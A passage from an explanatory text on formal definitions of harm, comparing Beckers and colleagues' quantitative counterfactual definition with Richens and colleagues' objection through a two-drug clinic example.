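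The two approaches also differ on the drugs in the clinic. Beckers and colleagues' later, quantitative definition compares each outcome with the best that any available action would have produced. With a default utility of 1, each treatment harms the 16 per cent of patients who die on it but would have lived on the other. The two treatments tie again on this measure because it is the same quantity as the average regret calculated earlier. Richens and colleagues object that people usually call a drug less effective, not harmful, if another would have worked better.
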